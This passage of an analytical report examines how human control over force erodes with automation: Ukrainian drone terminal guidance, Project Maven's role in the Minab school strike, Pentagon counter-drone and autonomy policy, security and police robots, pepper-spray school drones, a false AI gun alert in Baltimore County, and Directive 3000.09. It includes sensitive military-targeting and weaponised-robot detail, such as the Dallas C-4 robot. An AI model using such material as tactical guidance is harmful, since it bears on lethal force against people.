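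Engineers responded with terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the screen, then marks it and confirms. Software then tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers toward it, even if the drone loses its signal. Kateryna Bondar, who also co-wrote the CSIS paper, estimated in an earlier 2025 study that terminal guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit that once needed five to ten drones for each hit would then need fewer than two.

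Saving labour is a second reason to automate. CSIS puts the crew of a single attack drone at three to six people: a pilot, someone to monitor the sensors and jamming, an engineer for the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. On those figures, using fewer drones also saves many people's time.

With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target, but nobody can call off the drone once the link drops, even if a civilian walks up to the target truck three seconds later. The software might also switch from the truck to a similar shape beside it. Being unable to call off a strike isn't a new kind of risk, since an artillery crew can't recall a shell either, and the drone is at least more likely than a shell to hit the target its operator chose.

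A drone that selects its own target flies to an area, looks for objects that resemble its targets and picks one without a person ever seeing it. Its hardware can be nearly identical to that of a drone whose pilot confirms the target. CSIS reports that recognition software that draws boxes around vehicles to help pilots is already routine in Ukraine. A developer could make that software select targets by removing the pilot's confirmation.

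It is unclear how far this has gone. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. Later in the same paper, it says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These claims conflict unless "fully autonomous" means something looser than doing everything by itself. The first claim is probably safer to rely on, because the second supports the paper's call for the United States to start experimenting now.

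The software also misses many targets. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told a reporter that automatic targeting catches less than half of them because the rest are camouflaged. Air Force Times cited this estimate alongside Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, which showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old for this field, and accuracy has probably improved since, but an enemy who learns what the software recognises will also get better at hiding from it.

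Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Since 2024 the Russian and Ukrainian armies have both flown drones that unspool a thin optical fibre behind them, which jammers can't affect. The pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away. The fibre hasn't replaced terminal guidance, because it adds weight, limits range and snags on trees. Losing the link creates pressure to find a remedy, but this one keeps the human check in place.

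Gradual slippage from observing to striking describes Ukraine's software better than its drones. Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield system, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew so that soldiers in Donbas could see what was in front of them. It then grew one application at a time, adding drone traffic control, identification of friendly units, and live video with AI analysis. The US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, now describes it as a single network that connects every drone, sensor and shooting platform. Nobody seems to have approved such a network in 2016. The map's purpose has changed, but commanders still make the decision to attack, and nobody has reported that this check has weakened.

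### Project Maven: from labels to targets

Project Maven also started because American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up a team to apply AI to the footage. Its first task was to label vehicles, buildings and people.

Google supplied some of the early software and told its employees that the software only flagged images for a human to review. Thousands of them objected in 2018, and the company let the contract lapse. Google had described the software accurately, but the employees were also right to worry that labeling a truck could be the first step toward attacking it.

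Palantir, an American data company, now makes the Maven Smart System. At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described how the system was used in the war with Iran. According to his account, reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified which unit was best placed to strike each target, and drafted plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can also suggest targets and help rank them, and that neither the military nor Palantir has shown any wish to remove people from the process.

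In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a formal programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget. The decision also made it, in effect, the central system in the Pentagon's effort to connect all its forces. Between the official decision that started Maven and this one, the system went from labelling what was on a screen to proposing what to destroy.

A commander still formally decides on every strike, but the work around that decision shrank from hours or days to minutes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 500 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. At five minutes each, 11 people could do it, and the commander's approval would look the same in the records.

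The test in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is whether a system can select and engage targets without further human intervention. People still read the directive as being about drones and missiles, and CSIS concludes that it should also cover the software that directs them. That seems right for software that can order an attack. But Maven, as described, only makes recommendations, so the stricter rules would not apply to it, even if the people approving its recommendations hardly looked at them.

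### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission reported the same death toll and found that a US airstrike with two cruise missiles was responsible. It said there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing the harm, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

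That much is well supported, but AI's part in it is not, chiefly because the Pentagon has not released its findings. Members of Congress demanded them in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). There was still no release date on 23 October, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The following account therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials.

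They agree that the error began when the United States classified the site as military years earlier and never corrected the record. In March, a US official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post that the first inquiry pointed to an American strike and probably an intelligence error (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the building had changed, but recorded it in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting cited by The Decoder. Commanders never saw the note. There is also an optional process for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested it.

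Accounts of Maven's role differ. In March, officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have been the cause, as Gizmodo reported, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since newer satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. But by the autumn, according to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, people involved in the internal review were saying that Maven had used the outdated record and put the site on its list of recommended targets. They also said that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

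凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American coverage, reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesman replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, each side thought the other was checking the information.

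These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People created the false record, the software passed it on, and the staff took the absence of a warning to mean the record was accurate. The staff made an error of omission, like those in Skitka's flight simulator study. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplified a failure it did not necessarily create.

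Nobody has shown that the school would have survived without Maven. Albergotti's sources thought the compound was probably already on a target list that Central Command has kept for decades, so planners using paper maps might also have struck it, perhaps a few days later. Other checks had weakened for reasons unrelated to software. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts. David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account doesn't contradict him, but a person can make the final decision and still add very little to it.

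Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that he could barely find people for it as early as 2017. If he is right, the military bought faster targeting software when it was already short of people able to question the results.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The added AI could help compensate for too much trust in software if it uses information the first system didn't. Comparing each target with a public map, as some targeting experts propose, would be an independent check of the kind that Ghanem recommends. But staff may assume the new check catches every error, as they seem to have assumed of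 the old one.

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including staff from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and includes the erosion of human control over life-and-death decisions among its concerns. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses at the hearing said human approval may not be enough to ensure real control over decisions made with AI. Several witnesses came from groups that campaign on the issue, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of what happened in Minab, though the experiments on people checking machines give good grounds for that fear.

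### The counter-drone memo

Small drones over military bases are one threat that has become faster and more common, and the Pentagon wants to shoot them down sooner. On 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a corrected version of his late-September memo on the subject. His promise that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection could, on its own, suggest that he had loosened the rules on firing.

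Judging by the contents that *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes, the memo is about the approvals a weapon needs before a base can have it and use it. It is meant to shorten delays of months, rather than the delays of seconds that matter when a drone is in the air. The corrected copy removed references to a particular government lawyer and sent legal reviews through a different office.

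The September version set out details on permission to use radio frequencies, security approval for software, and safety reviews, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), which reproduces the department's announcement, adds that a request left unanswered for 30 days goes to Hegseth's office, and that the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Whether a system is reviewed again therefore depends largely on who decides which changes are material. A software update that lets a system track targets by itself should obviously count, but each in a series of small updates might seem too minor.

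The memo also requires officials who refuse or delay a request to use counter-drone equipment to record the decision as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. In the terms of the threshold rule, they must record L, the loss from waiting. Vincent describes no similar requirement for officials who approve a request to record C, the harm from a mistake. This gives officials a reason to approve doubtful requests, since approval involves less paperwork.

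An earlier memo, from December 2025, did change the rules for firing. In it, Hegseth gave base commanders authority to act against drones beyond the fence line and counted unauthorised surveillance as a threat. A commander may now act against a drone that is only filming, even outside the base. The Department of War's *Fact Sheet* (the department is the Defense Department under its newer name) says the department deliberately avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to leave commanders more room. Neither memo hands the decision to a machine, but the 2025 one deserves more attention from anyone worried about mistaken shootings.

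### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would put the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters, which would build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. The name suggests more autonomy than the plan does, since most military drones still have a pilot and the published mission does not specify who approves a strike.

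The size of the budget may do more than the mission to increase autonomy. The group that CSIS expects to form the core of such a command started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon then requested about $54 billion for it for 2027, 240 times as much. No military could find three to six people for every drone that $54 billion would buy, so software would have to do much of what crews do now, even if no one had set out to reduce the human role.

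The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. Creating a combatant command requires a law, and a memo of 30 November only sets targets of naming a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and having a first working version by 1 October. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that if Congress doesn't act, the memo provides for the defence secretary to delegate powers he already has, so parts of the command could be running before Congress votes on it.

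## Civilian deployments: robots used by police, schools and private guards

### Patrol robots that customers gave up

Many civilian customers were giving up the few robots they had while the Pentagon was asking for billions of dollars to expand its drone forces. Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom, searched news articles and contacted contract holders to find American security-robot deployments since 2015. *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published jointly with 404 Media in August 2026, reports at least 21 deployments, at least 13 of which had ended. Knightscope had won the most contracts and had most of the cancellations.

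This method favours robots that attracted attention. City contracts are public, and accidents make the news, as when a Knightscope robot rolled into a fountain in Washington in 2017. A warehouse that has leased a robot for five years may not appear in any public record. The real number of deployments is therefore probably much higher, and the share that ended (62% here) could be too high or too low. Some customers never replied, so some of the other eight programmes may also have ended.

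Dublin, a city outside Columbus, Ohio, planned a two-year trial of a Knightscope robot in a downtown park but ended it in May 2026, after less than ten months. A spokeswoman said the robot hadn't fully met the city's needs, had identified no criminal incidents and had led to no tickets or arrests. The robot may have deterred crime or missed it, or there may have been very little crime in the park to find.

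San Antonio International Airport had more basic complaints after a one-month test in 2024. Its robot struggled to scan badges, communicate and find its way around, and it didn't respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. The airport turned down a one-year, $21,000 lease. Price was probably not the main obstacle, since private guards earn about $40,000 a year on average and covering one post around the clock takes more than four of them.

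More authority wouldn't have solved these problems, since permission to lock an open door doesn't help a robot that has trouble reaching it. In Tempe, Arizona, one robot seems to have gone from ordering people to leave a business campus to only observing them. A video of an onlooker outwitting the robot, a Daxbot made by an Oregon company, went viral. The man who posted it told Proof News that the robots later stopped shouting at him and would just pause, look at him and roll on, and that they then disappeared. This is one visitor's account, and neither the company nor the campus has explained the change.

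Customers that give up a robot can later buy more. New York's police returned a leased Boston Dynamics robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry and bought new ones two years later.

Knightscope has responded to its cancellations by adding people. Early in 2026 it bought Event Risk, a national security guard company, and Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, told Proof News that neither technology nor people can do everything. In November, SecurityInfoWatch's Rodney Bosch (2026) reported in *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges* that executives still described their strategy as combining robots with traditional guards. The company also advertises software for closing 90% of events before a human sees them. It appears to be automating the sorting of alerts while hiring people to respond to them, so a guard may still arrive in person after software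 alone has decided which incidents need one.

The cancellations show that these robots were often a disappointing product. They are weaker evidence on whether robots gradually gain authority to act, because a trial of one month or ten gives an organisation little time to expand a robot's role. Proof News counted contracts but did not record what each robot had permission to do. Any growth in authority would probably happen at sites that kept their robots for years, which the count is most likely to miss.

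### Dallas, 2016

On 7 July 2016, a US Army veteran named Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas at the end of a protest against police shootings. Officers cornered him inside a college building, and negotiators talked to him for about two hours. He said he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs. The police chief, David Brown, asked his tactical team for a plan that wouldn't expose them to more gunfire.

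Police had bought the bomb-disposal robot to keep officers away from explosives, but within a few hours the team had adapted it to deliver a bomb. They attached about a pound of C-4 to its arm, drove it close to Johnson by remote control and set off the charge, which killed him. This was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot.

Brown approved the plan, and officers steered the robot and detonated the explosive. The robot detected nothing and made no decision. The police had therefore given it a new tool without weakening the human check, as in the imagined case of a police Spot carrying tear gas. This wasn't slippage, because a named official knew exactly what he was authorising. Dallas does show how little a robot's original purpose limits its later use, since an arm that can remove a bomb can also deliver one.

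In January 2018, a Dallas County grand jury declined to indict the officers. Grand juries decide whether there is enough evidence to charge someone, so this decision set no standard for when police may use a robot to kill.

No American police force is publicly known to have killed anyone with a robot since the Dallas standoff. Such a death would be very hard to keep out of the news, so the lack of reports is fairly strong evidence that there hasn't been one. Many departments own similar robots, the officers in Dallas faced no charges, and San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to allow police to use robots this way, though they soon reversed the decision. If one precedent were enough to make the practice spread, it should have spread by now. But few standoffs resemble the one in Dallas, where the gunman was alone, cornered and still threatening to kill. In the Hyannis standoff, police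 used the robot dog only to corner the gunman.

### Police drones sent to alarms

Police drones usually carry cameras instead of weapons, but software can do much more of their work. Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, and many departments now run "drone as first responder" programmes. Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, mentions drones and remotely piloted robots that examine suspicious packages and send back video from fires and armed standoffs.

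In the most automated police systems, a drone waits in a dock on a roof. An emergency call, a gunshot sensor or a licence-plate camera supplies a location, and software can open the dock, plan the route and fly the drone there. An officer watches the video, and people still decide whether to send a patrol car, stop someone or make an arrest.

Human approval before launch is less secure. Federal aviation rules for outdoor flights require a pilot who is responsible for the drone and able to take control of it, but they don't require that pilot to make the decision to launch. In Baum and Laux's terms, the rules require a switch (the ability to take control) and let each department decide whether to add a gate (approval before launch). In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules for long-distance flights that would relax the requirements further, letting staff without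 a pilot's certificate supervise highly automated drones.

Launching a drone automatically after a gunshot-sensor alert is easier to defend than most autonomous responses. Chicago's inspector general found in 2021 that about 9% of police responses to such alerts turned up evidence of a gun crime. If a drone arrives first and its camera shows an empty street, the dispatcher can cancel the patrol car, and nobody nearby has to meet armed officers who expect a gunman. But the drone will mostly film people who have done nothing wrong, probably residents of neighbourhoods with many sensors.

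### School drones built to use force

Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, has installed drones equipped with pepper spray inside schools, a system it sells as Campus Guardian Angel. Justin Marston, an entrepreneur, and Bill King, a retired Navy SEAL, founded the company in 2023. Marston got the idea from the small drones that harass soldiers in Ukraine. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* reports that at least nine schools are due to have the drones this school year: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado.

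The first school was Deltona High School, near Orlando. WPTV's *Florida begins deploying drones at schools to stop mass shootings* describes 13 boxes of three drones each, in places such as the cafeteria, the gym and the auditorium. The drones cover only the parts of the 72-acre campus that the company and local officials considered most vulnerable.

The company aims to respond within five seconds of an alert, confront the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within about a minute. Pilots in Austin, many of them competitive drone racers, fly the drones through the halls using live video and a 3D model of the building. Marston describes the escalation in Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters*. First, the drone sounds a siren while the pilot tells the person to drop the gun and surrender. The pilot then uses pepper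 spray and, if that fails, flies the drone into the attacker at 50 or 60 miles an hour, which Marston compares to a blow from a baseball bat. King told ClickOrlando (*Deltona High School will deploy new drones for emergencies on campus*, 2026) that the pilots would escalate much faster in a case like the 2018 Parkland shooting, where a gunman fired into classrooms.

Mithril designed these drones to use less-lethal force, and legislators voted to fund them knowing that, so they did not develop from a milder system. They still matter here because they are among the first machines to keep the means of force permanently ready inside ordinary civilian buildings.

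#### Whether a camera can launch them

Accounts differ on what triggers a response. Campus Safety's *Highland Park ISD Considers Drones for Active Shooter Prevention* reports that, at an early demonstration in Texas, Marston said a teacher alerts the company by pressing a button. DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, adds a second trigger, an AI camera that detects a weapon. Read on its own, this description could mean that the camera launches the drones.

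The more detailed accounts suggest otherwise. Deltona's district uses ZeroEyes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Volusia Schools adopt AI gun detection technology to enhance campus safety*, and ZeroEyes staff check each image before they alert anyone. King told ClickOrlando that the detection gives his team a cue, a location and a picture. Marston said that the team on the watch floor would "hit the button", according to Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs active shooter* (2026). ZeroEyes' *Amos P. Godby High School First in Nation to Deploy Three-Tier Security* is vaguer about another Florida school, where the drones deploy "in tandem" with a confirmed alert or when someone presses a panic button. A camera detection can therefore probably lead to a call to the pilots, but no account shows one launching a drone without a person. If the early description was complete, more kinds of alert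 can now prompt a launch, but there is still a human check.

Having two sets of reviewers may be a weaker check than it seems. If someone at ZeroEyes mistakes a toy for a gun, the pilots in Austin see the same picture, already confirmed by an expert, and have five seconds to respond. Their judgement is hardly independent, which is the problem Ghanem describes. Once the drone arrives, its camera gives them a much better look. It might make sense to launch on weak evidence and decide more carefully whether to use the pepper gel, whose effects are much harder to reverse. A needless flight down a corridor can still frighten or hit someone, but the pilot can end it at once.

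#### Who may authorise force

In November 2025 The Washington Times (2025) reported that only a sworn school district officer could authorise any use of force. In April 2026 DroneXL reported that Mithril's pilots reserved the right to act independently during an attack, though Marston said the company would defer to the police in most cases. Either the company relaxed its rule between the two reports or the earlier one overstated how strict it was.

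A human decides in both versions, so classifying them by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop does not distinguish them. A sworn officer works for the public and answers to it, while a contractor's pilot is more than a thousand miles away and may be as young as 18. DroneXL points out that the FAA has no clear authority over flights inside buildings, so the pilots work to the company's own training standards. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Georgia also plans to test the drones in schools both with and without resource officers (police officers stationed at a school). At a school without one, the pilots would have to reach some other officer within seconds or decide for themselves.

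The company's teams may also have to deal with several schools at once. King told Government Technology that four teams could protect every school in Texas, because he could find no record of the state coming close to four simultaneous attacks. But the teams would also have to answer false alarms from about 9,000 public schools. Suppose each school had one false alarm a year, at a random moment in 180 seven-hour school days, and each alarm occupied a team for ten minutes. About 4% of alarms would then come when all four teams were busy. With three false alarms per school, about 77% would. Hoax threats, which often hit many schools on the same day, would make the shortage worse. If its teams were often busy, the company would have a strong reason to shorten its checks or let software handle the first few seconds.

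#### Costs, objections and results

Florida spent $557,000 on its three-school trial and has approved another $564,000 for the following year. At the time of The Washington Times' report, a box of three drones cost about $9,000. The education finance researcher Marguerite Roza estimated from the newspaper's data that the system cost about $20 per student per year, compared with $220 for a full-time security officer. The company's later figure is $8 per student per month, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings* (2026), or $96 over twelve months, nearly five times Roza's estimate. That is still less than the cost of an officer, but the company says schools need both.

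Speed is the best argument for the drones. Police take minutes to arrive, and Marston says that most of the shooting happens in the first two minutes. A pilot in Austin is also in no danger, and so can look twice before using force. But Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Wall Street Journal that people will overuse force when it is easy, remote and free of risk. Both effects are plausible, and nobody can tell which is stronger until pilots have faced real alarms.

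Other objections are practical. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that gunmen move quickly and that several teachers often press their buttons at once, which makes it hard to tell where the attacker is. Curtis Lavarello, another consultant, worries that a pilot might attack a fleeing student or a police officer by mistake. The drones can break some windows but can't fly through closed doors. In the 2022 massacre in Uvalde, Texas, which Marston cites as an inspiration, the gunman was behind a closed classroom door.

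Nobody has yet reported a drone flight against a real attacker, or a mistaken one against a student. In August, WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* reported that the company was still finishing the Florida installations as classes resumed. Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026), from mid-October, describes Deltona as the first school to try the idea.

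School shootings are too rare to provide a useful test of the drones. Education Week counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in the United States by 21 May 2026, a pace of about 34 a year. With roughly 100,000 public schools nationwide, nine average schools would expect one such shooting about every 330 years. Florida instead plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask people whether they feel safer. The survey could make the drones look successful even if they never worked. The state could learn more by counting how often people summoned the drones by mistake and recording how far the pilots went before they noticed the mistake.

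Von Quednow reports in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting* that Marston told CNN the company had applied for grants to pay for a formal study in a peer-reviewed journal. For now, nearly all the performance figures come from the company itself, and some need careful reading. The Washington Times reported a trial with 500 drones at "dozens" of schools, but the same article listed only four Texas schools and one in Washington as hosting tests that year.

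The drones could also be used for incidents other than shootings. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight but could intervene if a student pulled a knife. Deltona's resource officer likes having extra eyes and ears on parts of the campus that he can't always see, which is a reason to fly the drones even when there is no shooting. TechSpot reports that Mithril has also given demonstrations to oil and gas producers, financial firms and retailers. Shops have far more thefts than shootings, so a retailer would have many more occasions to consider using the drones, nearly all of them less serious than a shooting.

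### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A system that cannot use force can still cause people to use force. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, holding a crisp packet. The school's cameras run Omnilert software that looks for guns in video, and it flagged him. Police officers arrived, pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. He told CNN affiliate WBAL that he had wondered whether he was about to die.

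People had reviewed and cancelled the alert well before police arrived, according to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Omnilert sent the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a police department official who works with the schools had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation.

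The principal didn't know about the cancellation. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The cancellation came as another text, which was easy to miss while zooming in on a phone. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

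The district's procedure required safety staff to validate an alert before calling the police, and under that procedure a cancelled alert went no further. Everyone else received alerts only "for awareness purposes". But a principal who sees what looks like a student with a gun will probably act on it, however the procedure classifies the alert, and the principal could still contact the police after safety staff had cancelled it.

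Sending unreviewed alerts to so many people makes such a mistake more likely. If 12 people besides the reviewers received each alert, and each had only a one-in-10,000 chance of acting on one that the reviewers had cancelled, 5,000 alerts would still produce about six mistaken calls. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations. It could also withhold the picture from principals until a reviewer has confirmed it, though in a real attack the people on site would then be warned a minute or two later.

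The police received less information than the principal had. Their department described the call as "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". An officer who hears that has no reason to suspect that the call began with a software alert, or that three officials had already dismissed the alert. Officers on the Vincennes similarly trusted a colleague's report without checking its source. The inspector general also noted that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

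School officials and Omnilert both said afterwards that the technology had worked as intended. That is fair for the detection software and its reviewers, which together are supposed to produce some false alarms and reject them quickly. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, which is close to the share of real alarms in the earlier hypothetical base-rate example. Other districts have similar problems. Education Week describes alerts in one district for a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre group's sword and a colour guard's rifle. These systems can also miss a real weapon. In January 2025, a student at a Nashville school killed a classmate and himself after gun-detection software missed his gun because he wasn't close enough to the cameras.

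It remains unclear what the Baltimore County software reacted to. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen, who saw the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software doesn't consider race or gender. But such software can still make more mistakes with some racial groups than with others, and only comparing its error rates across groups would show whether it does. The grandfather has also asked whether the principal would have called for help about white students, which can't be determined by testing the software.

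Maryland had ordered a study of weapon detection in its schools earlier that year. The first year of the two-year study went into documenting which systems each district uses, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). The published reports will leave out details about individual schools and districts, so parents at Kenwood won't learn from them how often the cameras there raise a false alarm.

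## Legal and policy texts: how written limits on robots were drawn and changed

Baltimore County's written rule about validating alerts failed because a principal could bypass it unintentionally. Changes of a few words weakened other written limits on robots while they were still in draft.

### San Francisco, 2022

California's AB 481 law requires each police force to list its military-style equipment and have an elected body approve the rules for using it. San Francisco's police had 17 remote-controlled robots, 12 of them fully working, which they used mostly to inspect possible bombs. Mission Local (2022) reported that the department's first draft policy did not mention whether robots could use lethal force.

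Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee reviewing the draft, added a sentence: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." A week later the police replaced it with wording that allowed robots as "a deadly force option" when lives were in imminent danger and that danger outweighed any other option. Peskin accepted the change because the police had persuaded him that lethal force might sometimes be the only choice. The Board of Supervisors approved the policy 8 to 3 on 29 November.

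The police version was arguably stricter than having no rule, as before. San Francisco had neither approved nor prohibited the use of force by robots, and Dallas police had killed a man with one of the same models. The new policy set a condition for such force, and only three senior officers could authorise it, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* objects that the public should decide whether anyone may use a robot this way before a policy names who may.

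Fortune (2022) reported that dozens of people protested outside City Hall and that the board reversed itself a week after the first vote. The board barred robots from using deadly force and sent the question back to committee. This is its last known decision on the matter.

The ban is narrower than Peskin's sentence, which covered all force. The police statement described using a robot to deliver an explosive charge that would "incapacitate or disorient" someone. The department classed this as intermediate force, or as the next category up if it caused serious injury or death. Under the ban, an officer could therefore argue that a charge meant to stun isn't deadly force unless it kills someone. That argument would be weak, since the same statement called the robot a potentially deadly option, but Peskin's wording would have ruled it out.

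Under the San Francisco proposal, officers would have steered the robot and set off the explosive charge. The argument was therefore about a new tool, not about letting a robot make decisions, although protesters' signs referred to killer robots. Police in Oakland had withdrawn similar wording a month earlier and said they hoped to return to it.

### North Dakota, 2015

Rick Becker, a Republican state representative, introduced a bill to require police to get a warrant for most drone surveillance and to bar them from arming drones with lethal or nonlethal weapons. After lobbying by a police officers' association, legislators limited the weapons ban to "lethal weapons" and passed the bill.

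North Dakota banned guns on police drones but left Tasers unregulated, as both had been before. News reports called it the first state to legalise police drones with Tasers, which was misleading because the law didn't authorise them. The police still gained from the amendment, since a later department could point out that legislators had considered banning nonlethal weapons and chosen not to.

Illinois went further in 2023 with a law that bars police from putting firearms, chemical irritants or any other "lethal or non-lethal weapon" on a drone. It also gave police more freedom to fly drones over parades and other public events, after a gunman attacked a Fourth of July parade in Highland Park in 2022. The law shows that legislators can allow more drone surveillance while still forbidding armed drones.

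Under state law, a North Dakota police department could probably fit a drone with pepper spray, but an Illinois department could not. However, the Illinois ban applies to law enforcement agencies, so it doesn't clearly cover a private contractor like Mithril.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2012) was the first detailed public policy of its kind. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone switches it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". In 2023 the department dropped the word "human", but the definition still refers to a person because the department also defined an operator as one.

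A weapon counts as autonomous even if someone is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, though it can find its own way to them. Under these definitions, a Ukrainian drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, even after it loses its radio link.

An operator may also select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which a commander sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it's unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected.

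Both versions of the directive require designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander could meet the standard by studying an area, concluding that it contains only enemy radars, and launching a weapon that finds and attacks them by itself.

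The directive has therefore never required a human in the loop. Yet a defence official told NOTUS in June 2026 that the department "maintains in Directive 3000.09" that an operator has always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The official may have been describing what the military does in practice, but outsiders can't check that. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not discuss the review of any particular weapon.

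### How the review changed

The main safeguard for autonomous weapons is a review by three senior officials, first before formal development and again before the military puts the weapon into use. Some weapons are exempt, mainly semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) changed several of these rules:

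| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets for exempt defensive weapons | Anything except "humans" | "Materiel targets" |
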